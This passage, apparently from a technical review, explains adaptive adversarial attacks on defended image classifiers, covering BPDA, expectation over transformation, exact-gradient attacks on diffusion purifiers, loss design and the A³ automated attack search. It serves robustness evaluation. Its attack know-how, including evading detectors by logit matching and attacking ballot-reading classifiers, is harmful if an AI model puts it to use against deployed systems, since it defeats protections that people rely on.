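For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues used the smooth ramp from the first section as the stand-in. With $l$ levels, digit $k$ is 1 when the pixel value exceeds $k/l$, and the ramp replaces it with $\min(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1)$. For a pixel of 0.66 and ten levels, the first six digits become 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, each with a derivative of 1, and the last four stay at zero. Rounding the ramp up recovers the digits, although they write that rounding down does. On a thermometer-encoded model without adversarial training, the attack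 by the encoding's inventors had left 50% robust accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.031$. BPDA left 0% at that bound and 1% at half of it.

The PixelDefend paper dismissed attacks on the whole system because the system's gradients vanish and take a lot of computation. It claimed 46% robust accuracy, which BPDA reduced to 9%.

### The replacements A³ tries

An expert chooses a stand-in after studying the defence. Making a defence's code differentiable is slow work for a person, and language-model agents often fail at it. A³ instead tests a short list of replacements:

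- It can remove a layer if the layer's input and output have the same size, whatever the layer does.
- It can use BPDA with the identity as the stand-in.
- It can use BPDA with a 1×1 convolution, which computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of the channels of the same input pixel.
- It can use BPDA with two convolutional layers separated by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so lets the stand-in be non-linear.

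A³ trains both convolutional substitutes to reproduce the outputs of the operation they replace. Removing the operation is cruder because it also changes the forward pass.

A³ chooses the replacement before the main search. It runs one default attack, APGD with the cross-entropy loss, first for every place where it could use BPDA and then for every layer it could remove. It keeps the version of the model on which the attack scores best and uses it as the surrogate for the rest of the search. Yao and colleagues report that choosing the surrogate took only a fraction of the total running time.

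An image that fools the surrogate may not fool the real model. In the rounding example, the surrogate omits the rounding step, and the image $(0.524,\ 0.176,\ 0.724)$ fools it with a lead of about −0.02. The real model rounds that image back to the original and classifies it correctly. A³ therefore counts an adversarial example only if it also fools the real model, so a bad surrogate can waste the search but cannot make a defence look weaker than it is.

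*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) follows the same rule in evaluating a new defence with a discontinuous forward pass. Because BPDA was insufficient, the paper generates adversarial examples on a surrogate and tests them on the real model. It also uses Square Attack, which needs no gradients, as a check.

### Which stand-in worked best

Yao and colleagues compared the three BPDA stand-ins on four defended models, using 50 steps of APGD with the cross-entropy loss. The three JPEG defences in the table also contain a reverse sigmoid, a layer proposed in 2018 that distorts the logits to stop people from copying a model by querying it. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent, so lower means a stronger attack.

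| Stand-in | Thermometer encoding | JPEG defence | JPEG defence on an adversarially trained model | JPEG defence on an energy-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 18.5 | 9.6 | 70.5 | 84.0 |
| 1×1 convolution | 8.9 | 10.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 |
| Two layers with ReLU | 3.7 | 14.9 | 74.1 | 86.2 |

An evaluator who tried only the identity function as a replacement for thermometer encoding would have measured 18.5% robust accuracy, five times the figure with the two-layer network. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the encoding being non-linear and therefore needing a non-linear replacement.

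The order reverses on all three JPEG defences. Yao and colleagues explain that the learned stand-ins can overfit when they train on limited data. A two-layer network could in principle copy its input, so its poor result probably comes from the fitting and not from a lack of capacity. Another difficulty is that learned stand-ins are trained to match an operation's outputs, while the attack needs useful derivatives. A network that reproduced rounding perfectly, for example, would have the same zero gradient as rounding itself.

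The identity function also suits JPEG because compression changes an image little. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examined how several image-cleaning methods respond to unaltered images and found that JPEG and simple blurring filters stay close to the identity.

### The reverse-sigmoid defence

The energy-based model in the last column is a classifier that also learns which images are typical. By itself, it had 5.16% robust accuracy under A³ at $\epsilon = 8/255$. Yao and colleagues then added JPEG compression and a reverse sigmoid. They had to extend AutoAttack with BPDA to run it on this version. Robust accuracy under the extended attack was 15.27%, so the additions seemed to have tripled the model's robustness. A³ removed both layers, attacked the remaining model and checked the results on the complete one. Robust accuracy under A³ was 5.24%, almost the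 same as for the classifier alone.

Yao and colleagues attribute the ten-point fall mainly to removing the reverse sigmoid. AutoAttack's result supports this, since AutoAttack could already get gradients through the JPEG step and still stalled. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reverse sigmoid, because A³ also removed the JPEG step and used different losses.

The same two layers made much less difference to the adversarially trained model. AutoAttack measured 60.72% and A³ 60.04%, compared with 60.01% for the classifier alone. Yao and colleagues' appendix shows that A³ kept both layers and only used the identity as a stand-in for JPEG, although they credit layer removal here as well.

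The energy-based model also shows why it is hard to judge replacements one at a time. In the table, its robust accuracy stays between 84% and 86% whichever stand-in replaces JPEG, presumably because the reverse sigmoid was still in place. Anyone looking only at those figures would conclude that the JPEG step hardly mattered. Removing the reverse sigmoid first would be worse, because JPEG would still block the gradient. The gradient would be zero before and after the removal, which would therefore seem useless. A³ avoids this second problem by trying BPDA first.

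This stage could still miss other combinations. Yao and colleagues call it exhaustive, but testing every combination of twenty removable layers would take over a million runs. A³ also chooses the surrogate using a single loss, so it may reject a replacement that would have helped only with a different loss.

### Averaging over random operations

If a defence rotates each image by a random angle, a pixel change that raises the loss at one angle may lower it at the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) follows the average instead. If $t$ is a random transformation drawn from a distribution $T$, then

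$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x)), y\big).$$

At every step, the attacker draws $n$ transformations, computes a gradient for each and averages the gradients. If a transformation is also non-differentiable, the attacker can use BPDA to compute each gradient. Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA with this averaging against a defence that rebuilds images from randomly chosen patches of clean images.

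One defence randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 32.8%. EOT reduced it to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on an image as successful only if the model misclassified it ten times out of ten. Against another defence, which randomly switches off parts of the network, ten samples per step gave useful gradients.

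EOT multiplies the computation an attack needs by $n$, but averaging reduces the noise only by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so halving the noise takes four times as many samples. A³ tunes $n$ between 1 and 40 for PGD and APGD. At the maximum settings of 500 steps and 40 samples per step, a single APGD run would need 20,000 gradients per image, so the time limit largely determines how much averaging the search can use.

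Yao and colleagues added random rotation to the two classifiers from their JPEG tests. The adversarially trained classifier's robust accuracy was 41.99% under A³ and 49.53% under AutoAttack. It was 60% without rotation, so the defence had made the classifier less robust. The energy-based classifier's robust accuracy was 13.45% under A³ and 22.29% under AutoAttack, compared with about 5% without rotation. Either rotation gave that classifier some real protection or the search missed a stronger attack, and these figures aren't enough to tell which.

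### Diffusion purification

Since 2022, the hardest test of these methods has been diffusion-based purification. DiffPure, the best-known example, adds random noise to an image and then removes it in many small steps with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. Each step has a usable derivative, but backpropagating through all of them takes more memory than most graphics processors have. DiffPure's original evaluation therefore approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that two re-evaluations put the figure at around 46%.

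*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) uses gradient checkpointing to compute the exact gradient. The attack saves the image and the random noise at each of the 100 denoising steps, but discards the network's internal values. During the backward pass, it reruns one step at a time, computes that step's derivative and multiplies it into the accumulated gradient. The memory needed for backpropagation no longer grows with the number of steps, but the running time roughly doubles.

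They tested DiffPure on 510 CIFAR-10 images, averaging each gradient over 20 samples and classifying each final image from 50 purified copies. DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy under attack with BPDA and 41.76% with exact gradients, compared with 93.72% on unaltered images. The five leading adversarially trained models that Yao and colleagues tested in 2021 kept between 57% and 63%. The BPDA result would make DiffPure far more robust than any of them, but the exact-gradient result puts it well behind all five.

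BPDA failed here because a diffusion purifier is far from the identity function. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that, unlike JPEG, these purifiers make substantial, structured changes even to clean images. A learned stand-in can also fail. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a diffusion purifier used a U-Net as the stand-in, a much larger network than those in A³. The defence still classified 69 of 100 images correctly, more than it had without an attack.

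BPDA was designed for operations whose true derivative carries no information. Here the derivative is informative but takes a lot of computation, so approximating it discards information the attacker could have used. *PurSAMERE* (2026), a purification defence, still relies on BPDA for its adaptive test and runs up to 200 steps to compensate for the approximate gradient. Extra steps can average out random errors, but they don't correct a gradient that is consistently wrong.

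Exact gradients do not always improve on BPDA. Du and colleagues also attacked a purifier that makes 1,500 small moves towards more typical images, each following the gradient of an "energy" network. Backpropagating through such a move requires the derivative of a gradient, a second-order term. *TARO* (2026) warns that an attack which treats the inner gradient as a constant omits this term and is no longer a true white-box attack. In the original energy network, the activation function makes the term zero, so the exact gradient is no better than BPDA. Du and colleagues trained a new version with a smooth activation, on which BPDA left 49.80% accuracy and exact gradients left 6.08%. They compare the 6.08% with the 54.90% published for the original, which is a different model. How far the original's accuracy would fall depends on whether adversarial examples made on the smooth version also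 fool it.

Even code meant to compute exact gradients can get them wrong. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in every earlier checkpointing implementation they examined. One likely fault was a rounding discrepancy that made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Some defences use the original input to steer the purification, and earlier code ignored the gradient through that path. Most attacks also averaged over too few purified copies of the input because they purified the copies one after another. Kassis and colleagues purified them in parallel and used up to 128.

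With these faults corrected, Kassis and colleagues measured robust accuracy below 17.19%. They counted an attack as successful if any one of several purified copies fooled the classifier, because they argue that a real attacker can often resubmit an image until it gets through. Their figure therefore isn't comparable with Du and colleagues' 41.76%.

Researchers also disagree about whether averaging is right for these defences. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging over all the random purifications produces a poor gradient, and concentrates the attack on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues found that this refinement weakened attacks once the gradients were correct, and that DiffHammer's code had computed them incorrectly. That favours plain EOT with correct gradients, at least until someone repeats the comparison independently. Twenty samples per step remains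 a common choice, used in *NADD* (2026) and by Du and colleagues.

A³'s library has no block for checkpointed gradients. A³ could remove a diffusion purifier, because the purifier's input and output are the same size, but it would then be attacking the classifier alone, and the purifier may undo the changes it finds. Someone could add the missing block, but running time would still be a problem, because Du and colleagues' attack takes about 18 minutes per image and A³ usually allows each attack at most three seconds.

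## Choosing and redesigning the loss

Even when a gradient reaches the pixels, it can steer the attack in the wrong direction. The attacker wants to maximise the success criterion $c$, but $c$ jumps from 0 to 1 when the prediction changes and is flat everywhere else. An attack therefore maximises a smoother loss, though high values of that loss are not guaranteed to coincide with errors. No single loss works best on every defence. By Yao and colleagues' count, Tramèr and colleagues used nine different losses to break thirteen defences.

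Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with ten classes and two altered versions of one image. In the first version, the model gave the correct class a probability of 30% and the next most likely class 20%, so the attack failed. In the second, it gave the correct class 35% but a wrong class 57%, so the attack succeeded. Cross-entropy depends only on the correct class's probability, so it was higher for the failed version (1.20) than for the successful one (1.06).

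With ten classes, a model is certainly wrong if the correct class's probability is below 10% and certainly right if it is above 50%. Between those values, cross-entropy alone doesn't determine whether the model is right. Liu and colleagues found that, for 1.5–3% of images on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, PGD raised cross-entropy without fooling the model, while another attack fooled it at a cross-entropy that was lower on average.

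### Five losses on one set of logits

A³ has five loss formulas. In these formulas, $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ is its probability, $y$ is the correct class and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest logit. The table applies each formula to a four-class model with logits (30, 10, 5, 0), where the first class is correct. The signs are set so that the attacker always maximises the loss.

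| Loss | Formula | Value | Derivative for each logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-z_y + \log\sum_i e^{z_i}$ | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | $(-2.1\times10^{-9},\ 2.1\times10^{-9},\ 1.4\times10^{-11},\ 9\times10^{-14})$ |
| Margin (hinge) | $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$ | −20 | (−1, 1, 0, 0) |
| True-class (L1 in A³) | $-z_y$ | −30 | (−1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | $\dfrac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$ | −0.8 | (−0.008, 0.04, −0.032, 0) |
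| Logit matching | $-\lVert z(x') - z(t)\rVert_2^2$ | −800 | (−40, 40, 0, 0) |

Logit matching needs a second image $t$, an unaltered picture from another class. The table assumes that its logits are (10, 30, 5, 0).

The cross-entropy gradient is tiny because the model is almost certain of its answer. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient would be enough if it were computed exactly. But 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits, so the correct class's probability, 0.999999998, rounds to 1, and the loss's derivative with respect to that class's logit, $p_y - 1$, becomes exactly zero. The derivatives for the other logits are still nonzero, but they may also round to zero during backpropagation to the pixels.

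Dividing all the logits by ten gives (3, 1, 0.5, 0). The classes keep their order, so the model makes the same prediction, but the cross-entropy derivative for the correct class is now −0.21. A developer could instead multiply a model's logits by ten, which would leave a cross-entropy attack with almost no gradient to follow without making the model any more robust. Rescaling does not change DLR, which is $-20/25$ for the original logits and $-2/2.5$ for the smaller ones, or −0.8 both times. Its denominator uses the third-largest logit because using the second-largest would make the ratio −1 for every correctly classified image.

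Because of its denominator, DLR's derivative for the third class is four times as large as for the correct class, so an attack can raise DLR by lowering the third logit without narrowing the gap between the top two. The margin loss avoids this, and the signs of its gradient do not depend on the scale of the logits either.

### When rounding removes the gradient

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found the rounding problem in undefended models. They trained six kinds of classifier to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper, then attacked them as a dishonest ballot printer might. One filled bubble had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, so the wrong class had a probability of about $10^{-43}$. Their software rounded this to zero, which made the whole gradient zero. For a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly blank or clearly filled bubbles, the gradient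 was zero at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles they tried.

DLR needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only its numerator, which is the margin loss. They compared it with cross-entropy, using APGD for both. At $\epsilon = 255/255$ the attacker may turn any image into any other, so no model can be robust. Yet a ResNet-20 had 100% robust accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the margin attack.

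With two classes, cross-entropy equals $\log(1 + e^m)$, where $m$ is the margin loss. This increases with $m$, so in exact arithmetic the two losses would move the attack in the same direction at every step. The entire difference between 100% and 0% therefore comes from rounding.

The effect depends on the model and the bound. At $8/255$ this same network kept 100% under both losses, and a simple linear classifier gave identical results under both at every bound. A second ResNet-20, whose training data also included ambiguous marks, kept 16.8% under the cross-entropy attack at $4/255$ and 64.7% at $16/255$, while the margin attack left 0% at both bounds. Athalye and colleagues include an attack that does no better at a larger bound among their warning signs.

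### A³'s loss grammar

In A³, a formula is only one part of a loss. The search also decides what the attack aims at and which of the model's outputs it uses:

```
L ::= untargeted loss with Z
    | targeted loss, n with Z
    | (targeted loss, n − untargeted loss) with Z
Z ::= logits | probabilities
```

An untargeted loss pushes the image away from the correct class, and any misclassification counts as success. A targeted loss pushes it towards a chosen wrong class, and A³ tries the $n$ wrong classes with the highest predicted probabilities. A targeted loss can be easier to optimise, even though it aims at only one class. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, explain why by comparing gradients. Untargeted cross-entropy raises the scores of all the wrong classes at once, each in proportion to its probability,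 so the attack may not concentrate on any of them. Targeted cross-entropy concentrates on one class but may miss an easier one.

The third form does both jobs, pushing towards a target $t$ and away from the correct class. For cross-entropy, Xie and colleagues' algebra shows that this is the margin loss by another route:

$$\log p_t - \log p_y = z_t - z_y .$$

The choice between logits and probabilities also changes some losses more than others. On probabilities, the true-class loss becomes $-p_y$. This rises exactly when cross-entropy does, so PGD would take the same steps with either. The margin loss becomes $p_{\max} - p_y$, where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability among the wrong classes. Xie and colleagues call this the probability margin and show that its gradient is a weighted sum of two others:

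$$\nabla(p_{\max} - p_y) = p_y\,\nabla(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla(\log p_{\max}).$$

The attack therefore spreads its effort over several classes but favours the leading one. Xie and colleagues report that it consistently beat other single attacks on highly ranked, adversarially trained models. They presented the loss as new in 2024, but A³'s grammar could already express it in 2021, and A³'s search chose it for one of the attacks on Stutz and colleagues' detector defence. The loss does not help against an overconfident model, because its gradient is almost as small as cross-entropy's (about $4\times10^{-9}$ on the logits (30, 10, 5, 0)).

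Logit matching is meant for evading detectors. Many detectors check for a property that separates adversarial images from natural ones, and an attacker can copy that property from a natural image. If the altered image has exactly the same logits as a real picture of a cat, a detector that reads only the logits cannot distinguish the two. An attacker can match other quantities in the same way, such as the activations inside a network, and so avoid optimising the detector's own formula, which may be awkward.

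Five formulas, three ways of aiming and two outputs would give 30 combinations, but cross-entropy works only on probabilities, which leaves 27. Yao and colleagues kept combinations that make little sense, such as DLR on probabilities or untargeted logit matching, just as they kept the weak base attacks. For C&W and FAB, A³ instead uses the losses from the software libraries.

### Which losses the search chose

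To measure what this choice adds, Yao and colleagues ran the search on nine defences with only two losses available, untargeted cross-entropy and the true-class loss on logits. The best search score was 3 points lower on average than with the full grammar. This figure is hard to translate into robust accuracy because it describes one attack at a time, and a later attack in the sequence might have made up some of the difference. But the restricted search could still choose between two losses, so an evaluator who used only cross-entropy might see a larger drop.

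Yao and colleagues also list the losses chosen in 25 searches, which cover all 24 defences and one repeat with a longer time limit. DLR appears 19 times, the margin loss 18, the true-class loss 16, cross-entropy 15 and logit matching once. Those totals are close together, but they include second and third attacks that sometimes broke no further images, in which case cross-entropy served as a tie-breaker. The first attacks are more informative:

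| Loss of the first attack | Searches |
|---|---|
| Margin | 10 |
| True-class | 6 |
| DLR | 5 |
| Cross-entropy | 2 |
| FAB's own loss | 2 |

Some losses with different labels share the same idea. Three of the six true-class losses and one of the two cross-entropy losses used the third form in the grammar, which compares a target with the correct class. These four, together with the margin and DLR losses, mean that 19 of the 25 searches began with a loss that directly compares two classes.

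Yao and colleagues conclude that evaluators should not use cross-entropy by default. They suggest that adversarial training with cross-entropy may teach a model to resist attacks that use that loss but not attacks that use others. The counts are consistent with this but don't test it, because many of the 24 defences obscure gradients or reject inputs, and cross-entropy could do badly on those for other reasons. The top candidates in a search also tend to score almost the same, so the choice for any one defence may be partly luck.

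### Searching for new formulas

A³ can only pick from formulas that people have written. In *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search*, Xia, Li and Li (2021) built AutoLoss-AR, a program that writes its own. They point out that a loss can fail because its highest point is not an error, as in the ten-class example above, or because the attack cannot reach the error at its highest point. A good formula has to suit both the model and the optimiser, which is difficult to work out by hand.

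AutoLoss-AR represents each formula as a tree. The leaves are the logits, the correct label (a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere) and the constants 0 and 1. The branches are twelve operators: add, multiply, negate, absolute value, inverse, square root, square, exponential, logarithm, maximum, sum and softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. Xia and colleagues altered the inverse, root and logarithm slightly so they also accept zero and negative numbers.

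The search uses genetic programming, which imitates breeding:

1. Create 100 random formulas, with trees at most 25 levels deep.
2. Score each one by running ten-step PGD with that formula as the loss on 1,000 images. The score is the share of images that the model then gets wrong, and a formula that produces invalid numbers scores zero.
3. Repeatedly draw three formulas at random and keep the best of the three.
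4. Swap branches between some of the survivors and randomly change others, then return to step 2. The search runs for 50 generations.

Because the score counts actual errors, a formula gains nothing from reaching high values on images that the model still classifies correctly.

Xia and colleagues ran a separate search on each of ten adversarially trained models, then tested the best formula with 100-step PGD. It reduced robust accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 points more than the best hand-made option, from a set that combined cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses with PGD or APGD. They repeated the search 15 times on six of the models, and 65 of the 90 searches beat the hand-made losses.

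They then simplified the winners into five short formulas. Two of them, with $z$ for the logits, are

$$\sum_i \exp\!\Big(\frac{10\,p_i}{\max_j p_j}\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad \exp\!\Big(-\max_i\,\operatorname{softmax}\big(z + 2\operatorname{softmax}(5z)\big)_i\Big).$$

In the first, the top class always contributes $e^{10}$, so only the other classes can raise the total. If the top two probabilities move from 60% and 30% to 50% and 40%, the second class's term grows from $e^5 \approx 148$ to $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$. The loss mainly rewards a small gap between the top two classes, much as the margin loss does.

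Neither formula contains the correct label, and one of the other three also omits it. Swapping the top two classes leaves the value unchanged, so these losses don't distinguish a correct prediction from a wrong one. They still work because the attack starts from a correctly classified image and drives it towards a tie, where a small step can change the prediction. But further steps may reverse that change, so an attack that uses these losses should save any misclassified image it produces along the way.

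Xia and colleagues tested whether the five formulas transfer to other models without a new search. They ran them on seven other adversarially trained models, at three bounds, with both PGD and APGD, for a total of 210 evaluations. Only three did worse than the best hand-made loss, all on the same model at the largest bound, $12/255$. In each setting, the best searched result beat the best hand-made one by 0.8 to 2.4 points. This comparison slightly favours the searched losses because it takes the best of ten searched results and the best of only five hand-made ones.

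Xia and colleagues explain the improvement with plots of the losses around images from one model. On one image, the cross-entropy loss peaked where the model was still correct. On another, the margin loss peaked where the model was wrong, but PGD failed to reach that peak. The losses found by search looked more like a smoothed version of the success criterion. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only a few plots.

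A more serious limit is that every model in the search and the transfer test was adversarially trained. Such models are rarely overconfident, so softmax was not a disadvantage in the search, and all five formulas contain it. On the logits (30, 10, 5, 0), the gradients of these formulas nearly vanish, as does the gradient of cross-entropy. The plain margin loss would be a safer choice against a defence that inflates its logits.

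### Optimising several losses together

If different losses break different images, an attacker can combine them. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, optimise eight at once: cross-entropy, margin, DLR, a variant of cross-entropy that also rewards a confident wrong class, and four of Xia and colleagues' five formulas. For every image, the attack keeps a small set of altered versions, $x + \delta_1, \dots, x + \delta_m$, and changes them together to solve

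$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m}\ \min_i\ \max_k\ L_i(x + \delta_k).$$

For each loss $L_i$, the inner maximum selects the version with the highest value. The minimum then selects the loss for which this value is lowest, and the attack tries to raise that loss. Suppose one version scores 5 on the first loss and 1 on the second, while another scores 2 and 4. The highest values are 5 and 4, so the attack tries to raise the second loss by changing the second version. Guo and colleagues replace the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations and optimise with APGD. Without the smoothing, the gradient would jump whenever a different loss or version was selected.

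As printed, the objective compares raw loss values, even though the losses have very different scales. The first searched formula above is always larger than $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$, while the margin loss is negative until the attack succeeds. Unless the code rescales the losses, that formula will almost never be the minimum.

Guo and colleagues tested 17 robust models, 12 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. With five versions per image, the combined attack had a success rate 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points higher than APGD with cross-entropy and five restarts. They also ran eight separate APGD attacks, one for each loss, and counted an image as broken if any of them succeeded. The combined attack did better than the separate attacks on ten models and worse on seven, with differences between −0.20 and +0.14 points. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the extra losses rather than from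 optimising them jointly. Joint optimisation might still save computation, since it used five versions per image and the separate attacks produced eight, but Guo and colleagues did not report measured running times.

The separate attacks also independently test Xia and colleagues' formulas. On all 17 models, including the ImageNet ones, the strongest single loss was one of the four found by search, although the original searches used only CIFAR images.

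Guo and colleagues then looked at which losses are often high on the same altered image. In about 60% of cases, one altered version scored well on all eight losses, so the losses agree more often than they conflict. The researchers used the remaining patterns to choose three losses, all found by search, and compared them with a hand-made set of cross-entropy, margin and DLR. On four models, the searched set with one version per image had a success rate 1.6 to 2.6 points higher than the hand-made set with three. With three versions per image, the searched set came within 0.1 points of the eight-loss attack or slightly beat it. The four models were among those used to find the patterns, so the test does not show how well the chosen losses would work on new models.

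### Changing the loss during an attack

An attack can also combine losses by using them one after another. Xie and colleagues' attack does this in two stages. The first stage either raises $p_{\max}$ or lowers $p_y$, alternating between restarts. The second stage starts from where the first ended and uses the full probability margin.

Liu and colleagues use five stages. The first lowers $p_y$, which for PGD amounts to climbing cross-entropy. In each later stage $n$, as long as the attack is still failing, the loss is essentially

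$$\frac{p_{\max} - p_y}{p_{\max} - p_{(n)}},$$

where $p_{(n)}$ is the $n$-th largest probability. From the third stage on, this resembles DLR with probabilities in place of logits. DLR's side effect becomes the purpose here: the attack pushes down the third-placed class, then the fourth and the fifth, to free probability for the leading wrong class. Some of that probability also goes to the correct class, so it is not obvious that this should help.

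In the paper's tests on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, with 500 steps per image, the staged attack succeeded on 54.3% of images on average, compared with 49.3% for PGD and 50.1% for APGD. C&W, which uses an older margin loss, reached 52.5%, so the older loss gave more than half of the improvement over PGD. The stages added the remaining 1.8 points.

A³'s grammar cannot express either of these attacks, because each base attack keeps one loss throughout. Chaining attacks does not help, because the next attack in a chain does not continue from the image the previous one produced. Someone would have to add a staged attack to the library as a new building block with its own settings. Liu and colleagues' version would need tuning. They chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by experiment, warn that new models or datasets may need different values, and recommend Bayesian optimisation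 to find them.

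## Searching the combinations and chaining the attacks found

The best settings for an attack can depend on its loss, and the best loss can depend on the base attack. A³ therefore searches over base attacks, settings and losses together, then chains several of the attacks it finds. It fixes only the surrogate in advance.

### The attack grammar

Yao and colleagues define the available attacks with a small grammar, in which `S` stands for any attack:

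```
S ::= S ; S
    | randomize S
    | EOT S, n
    | repeat S, n
    | try S for n
    | base attack with settings, with loss
```

The last line supplies a base attack, and the others modify or combine attacks. Of the settings introduced earlier, `randomize` controls the randomness, `EOT` the gradient averaging, `repeat` the repeats and `try` the time limit. Repeating an attack helps only if the attack is random.

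In a sequence `s1 ; s2`, A³ runs `s1` on an image and keeps the result if it is adversarial. Otherwise it runs `s2`, starting again from the original image. Apart from random variation, the order affects how long the sequence takes but not which images it succeeds on. This grammar can express AutoAttack as a sequence of four base attacks with fixed settings.

The search does not cover all of these choices. Randomness is generally on, except for DeepFool and C&W, which start from the original image by design. If the model has no random components, A³ sets `EOT` to a single run. The user chooses the time limit and the sequence length, which was three attacks in most experiments.

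### The algorithm step by step

1. Choose the surrogate with a default attack, as described earlier.
2. Start with an empty sequence of attacks.
3. Set aside every test image that the sequence has already broken.
4. Draw 100 of the remaining images at random.
5. Run 64 trials on those images. In each one, a statistical model (the estimator) proposes a base attack, settings and a loss. A³ runs this attack, scores it and updates the estimator.
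6. Keep the best quarter of the trials, double the number of images and score the survivors again. Repeat until one attack is left.
7. Add that attack to the sequence and return to step 3, until the sequence is long enough.

The score of an attack $a$ on a set of images $D$ is

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[c\big(f, a(x,f), x\big) - \lambda\, l_a(x)\Big],$$

where $c$ is the success criterion and $l_a$ is the cross-entropy loss that the attack reached. On 100 images, success rates differ in steps of one percentage point, so several trials often tie. The second term is there to break the ties. As printed, with a positive $\lambda$, it would favour the attack that had raised the loss less, so the intended sign is presumably the opposite.

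The tie-breaker matters most in the second and third rounds, when only the harder images remain and many trials may break none of them. Cross-entropy then decides the ranking, although it doesn't reliably predict errors.

### How the estimator proposes a trial

A³'s estimator is a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), a common tool for tuning machine-learning models. Mura and colleagues' Bayesian optimisation predicts a score from the settings. TPE works in the other direction, estimating which settings are typical of good trials and which are typical of bad ones. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, describes the procedure for problems where lower scores are better. For A³, where higher is better, it becomes:

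1. Run some random trials to begin with.
2. Split all the trials so far into a small group with the best scores and a larger group with the rest.
3. Estimate two densities. For any choice of settings $\theta$, $\ell(\theta)$ measures how common it is in the better group, and $g(\theta)$ how common it is in the worse group.
4. Draw candidates from $\ell$, and run the one with the highest ratio $\ell(\theta)/g(\theta)$.
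5. Add the result to the history and return to step 2.

For a numerical setting such as the step size, every past trial contributes a bell curve centred on the value it used. The density is a weighted average of these curves and a broad prior, which keeps untried values possible. One of the original versions of TPE puts the top 15% of trials in the better group.

As a simplified example of choosing a base attack, suppose A³ has run 20 trials. The better group holds three of them, two with APGD and one with PGD. The worse group holds the other 17, including four with APGD and four with NES. Each trial counts as one vote, and the prior adds one more vote to each group, divided equally among the eight base attacks. For APGD, $\ell = 2.125/4 = 0.53$ and $g = 4.125/18 = 0.23$, a ratio of 2.3. For NES, $\ell = 0.125/4 = 0.03$, and the ratio is 0.14. The next trial will probably use APGD, but NES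 could still be chosen.

Choosing by this ratio is equivalent to choosing the settings most likely to beat the threshold between the two groups, however small the improvement. TPE therefore tends to search close to its earlier successes, as Watanabe notes.

The "tree" handles settings that exist only for some attacks, such as the number of samples per gradient estimate, which NES has and FGSM does not. *Auto-WEKA* (2012), which used TPE to choose among learning algorithms, explains that the estimator follows only the branches in use and keeps a separate one-dimensional density for each setting. It treats settings on different branches as independent. If A³'s implementation does the same, it can learn which step sizes and which numbers of steps suit PGD, but not which pairs work well together.

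Yao and colleagues recorded 100 trials on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model. An even split would have given each base attack 12 or 13 trials, but TPE gave APGD 18 and NES 7. A trial that exceeds the time limit scores minus infinity, so it falls into the worse group and makes similar proposals less likely.

In the same experiment, PGD's score varied widely with its settings, while APGD's was very stable. This probably gives APGD an advantage in a short search, since each base attack is tried only about eight times on average in 64 trials. APGD was the first attack in 18 of the 25 sequences that A³ produced.

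### Successive halving

Running all 64 trials on the full test set would take far too long, but 100 images give only a rough ranking. If an attack breaks half of all images, its success rate measured on 100 images has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A³ therefore tests only the most promising attacks on more images.

The idea comes from successive halving. The version in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) gives every candidate an equal share of the available computation, discards the worse half and repeats until one is left. A³ keeps a quarter of the candidates instead of half, and doubles the number of images each round.

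| Stage | Attacks | Images | Attacks × images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scores | 64 | 100 | 6,400 |
| After one cut | 16 | 200 | 3,200 |
| After two cuts | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Total | | | 11,200 |

The best of the last four attacks joins the sequence. Scoring all 64 on 400 images would have taken 25,600 runs. A³ may discard the best attack after the first stage because of an unlucky sample, but this usually makes little difference because the top attacks tend to perform almost equally well.

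### The cost of the search

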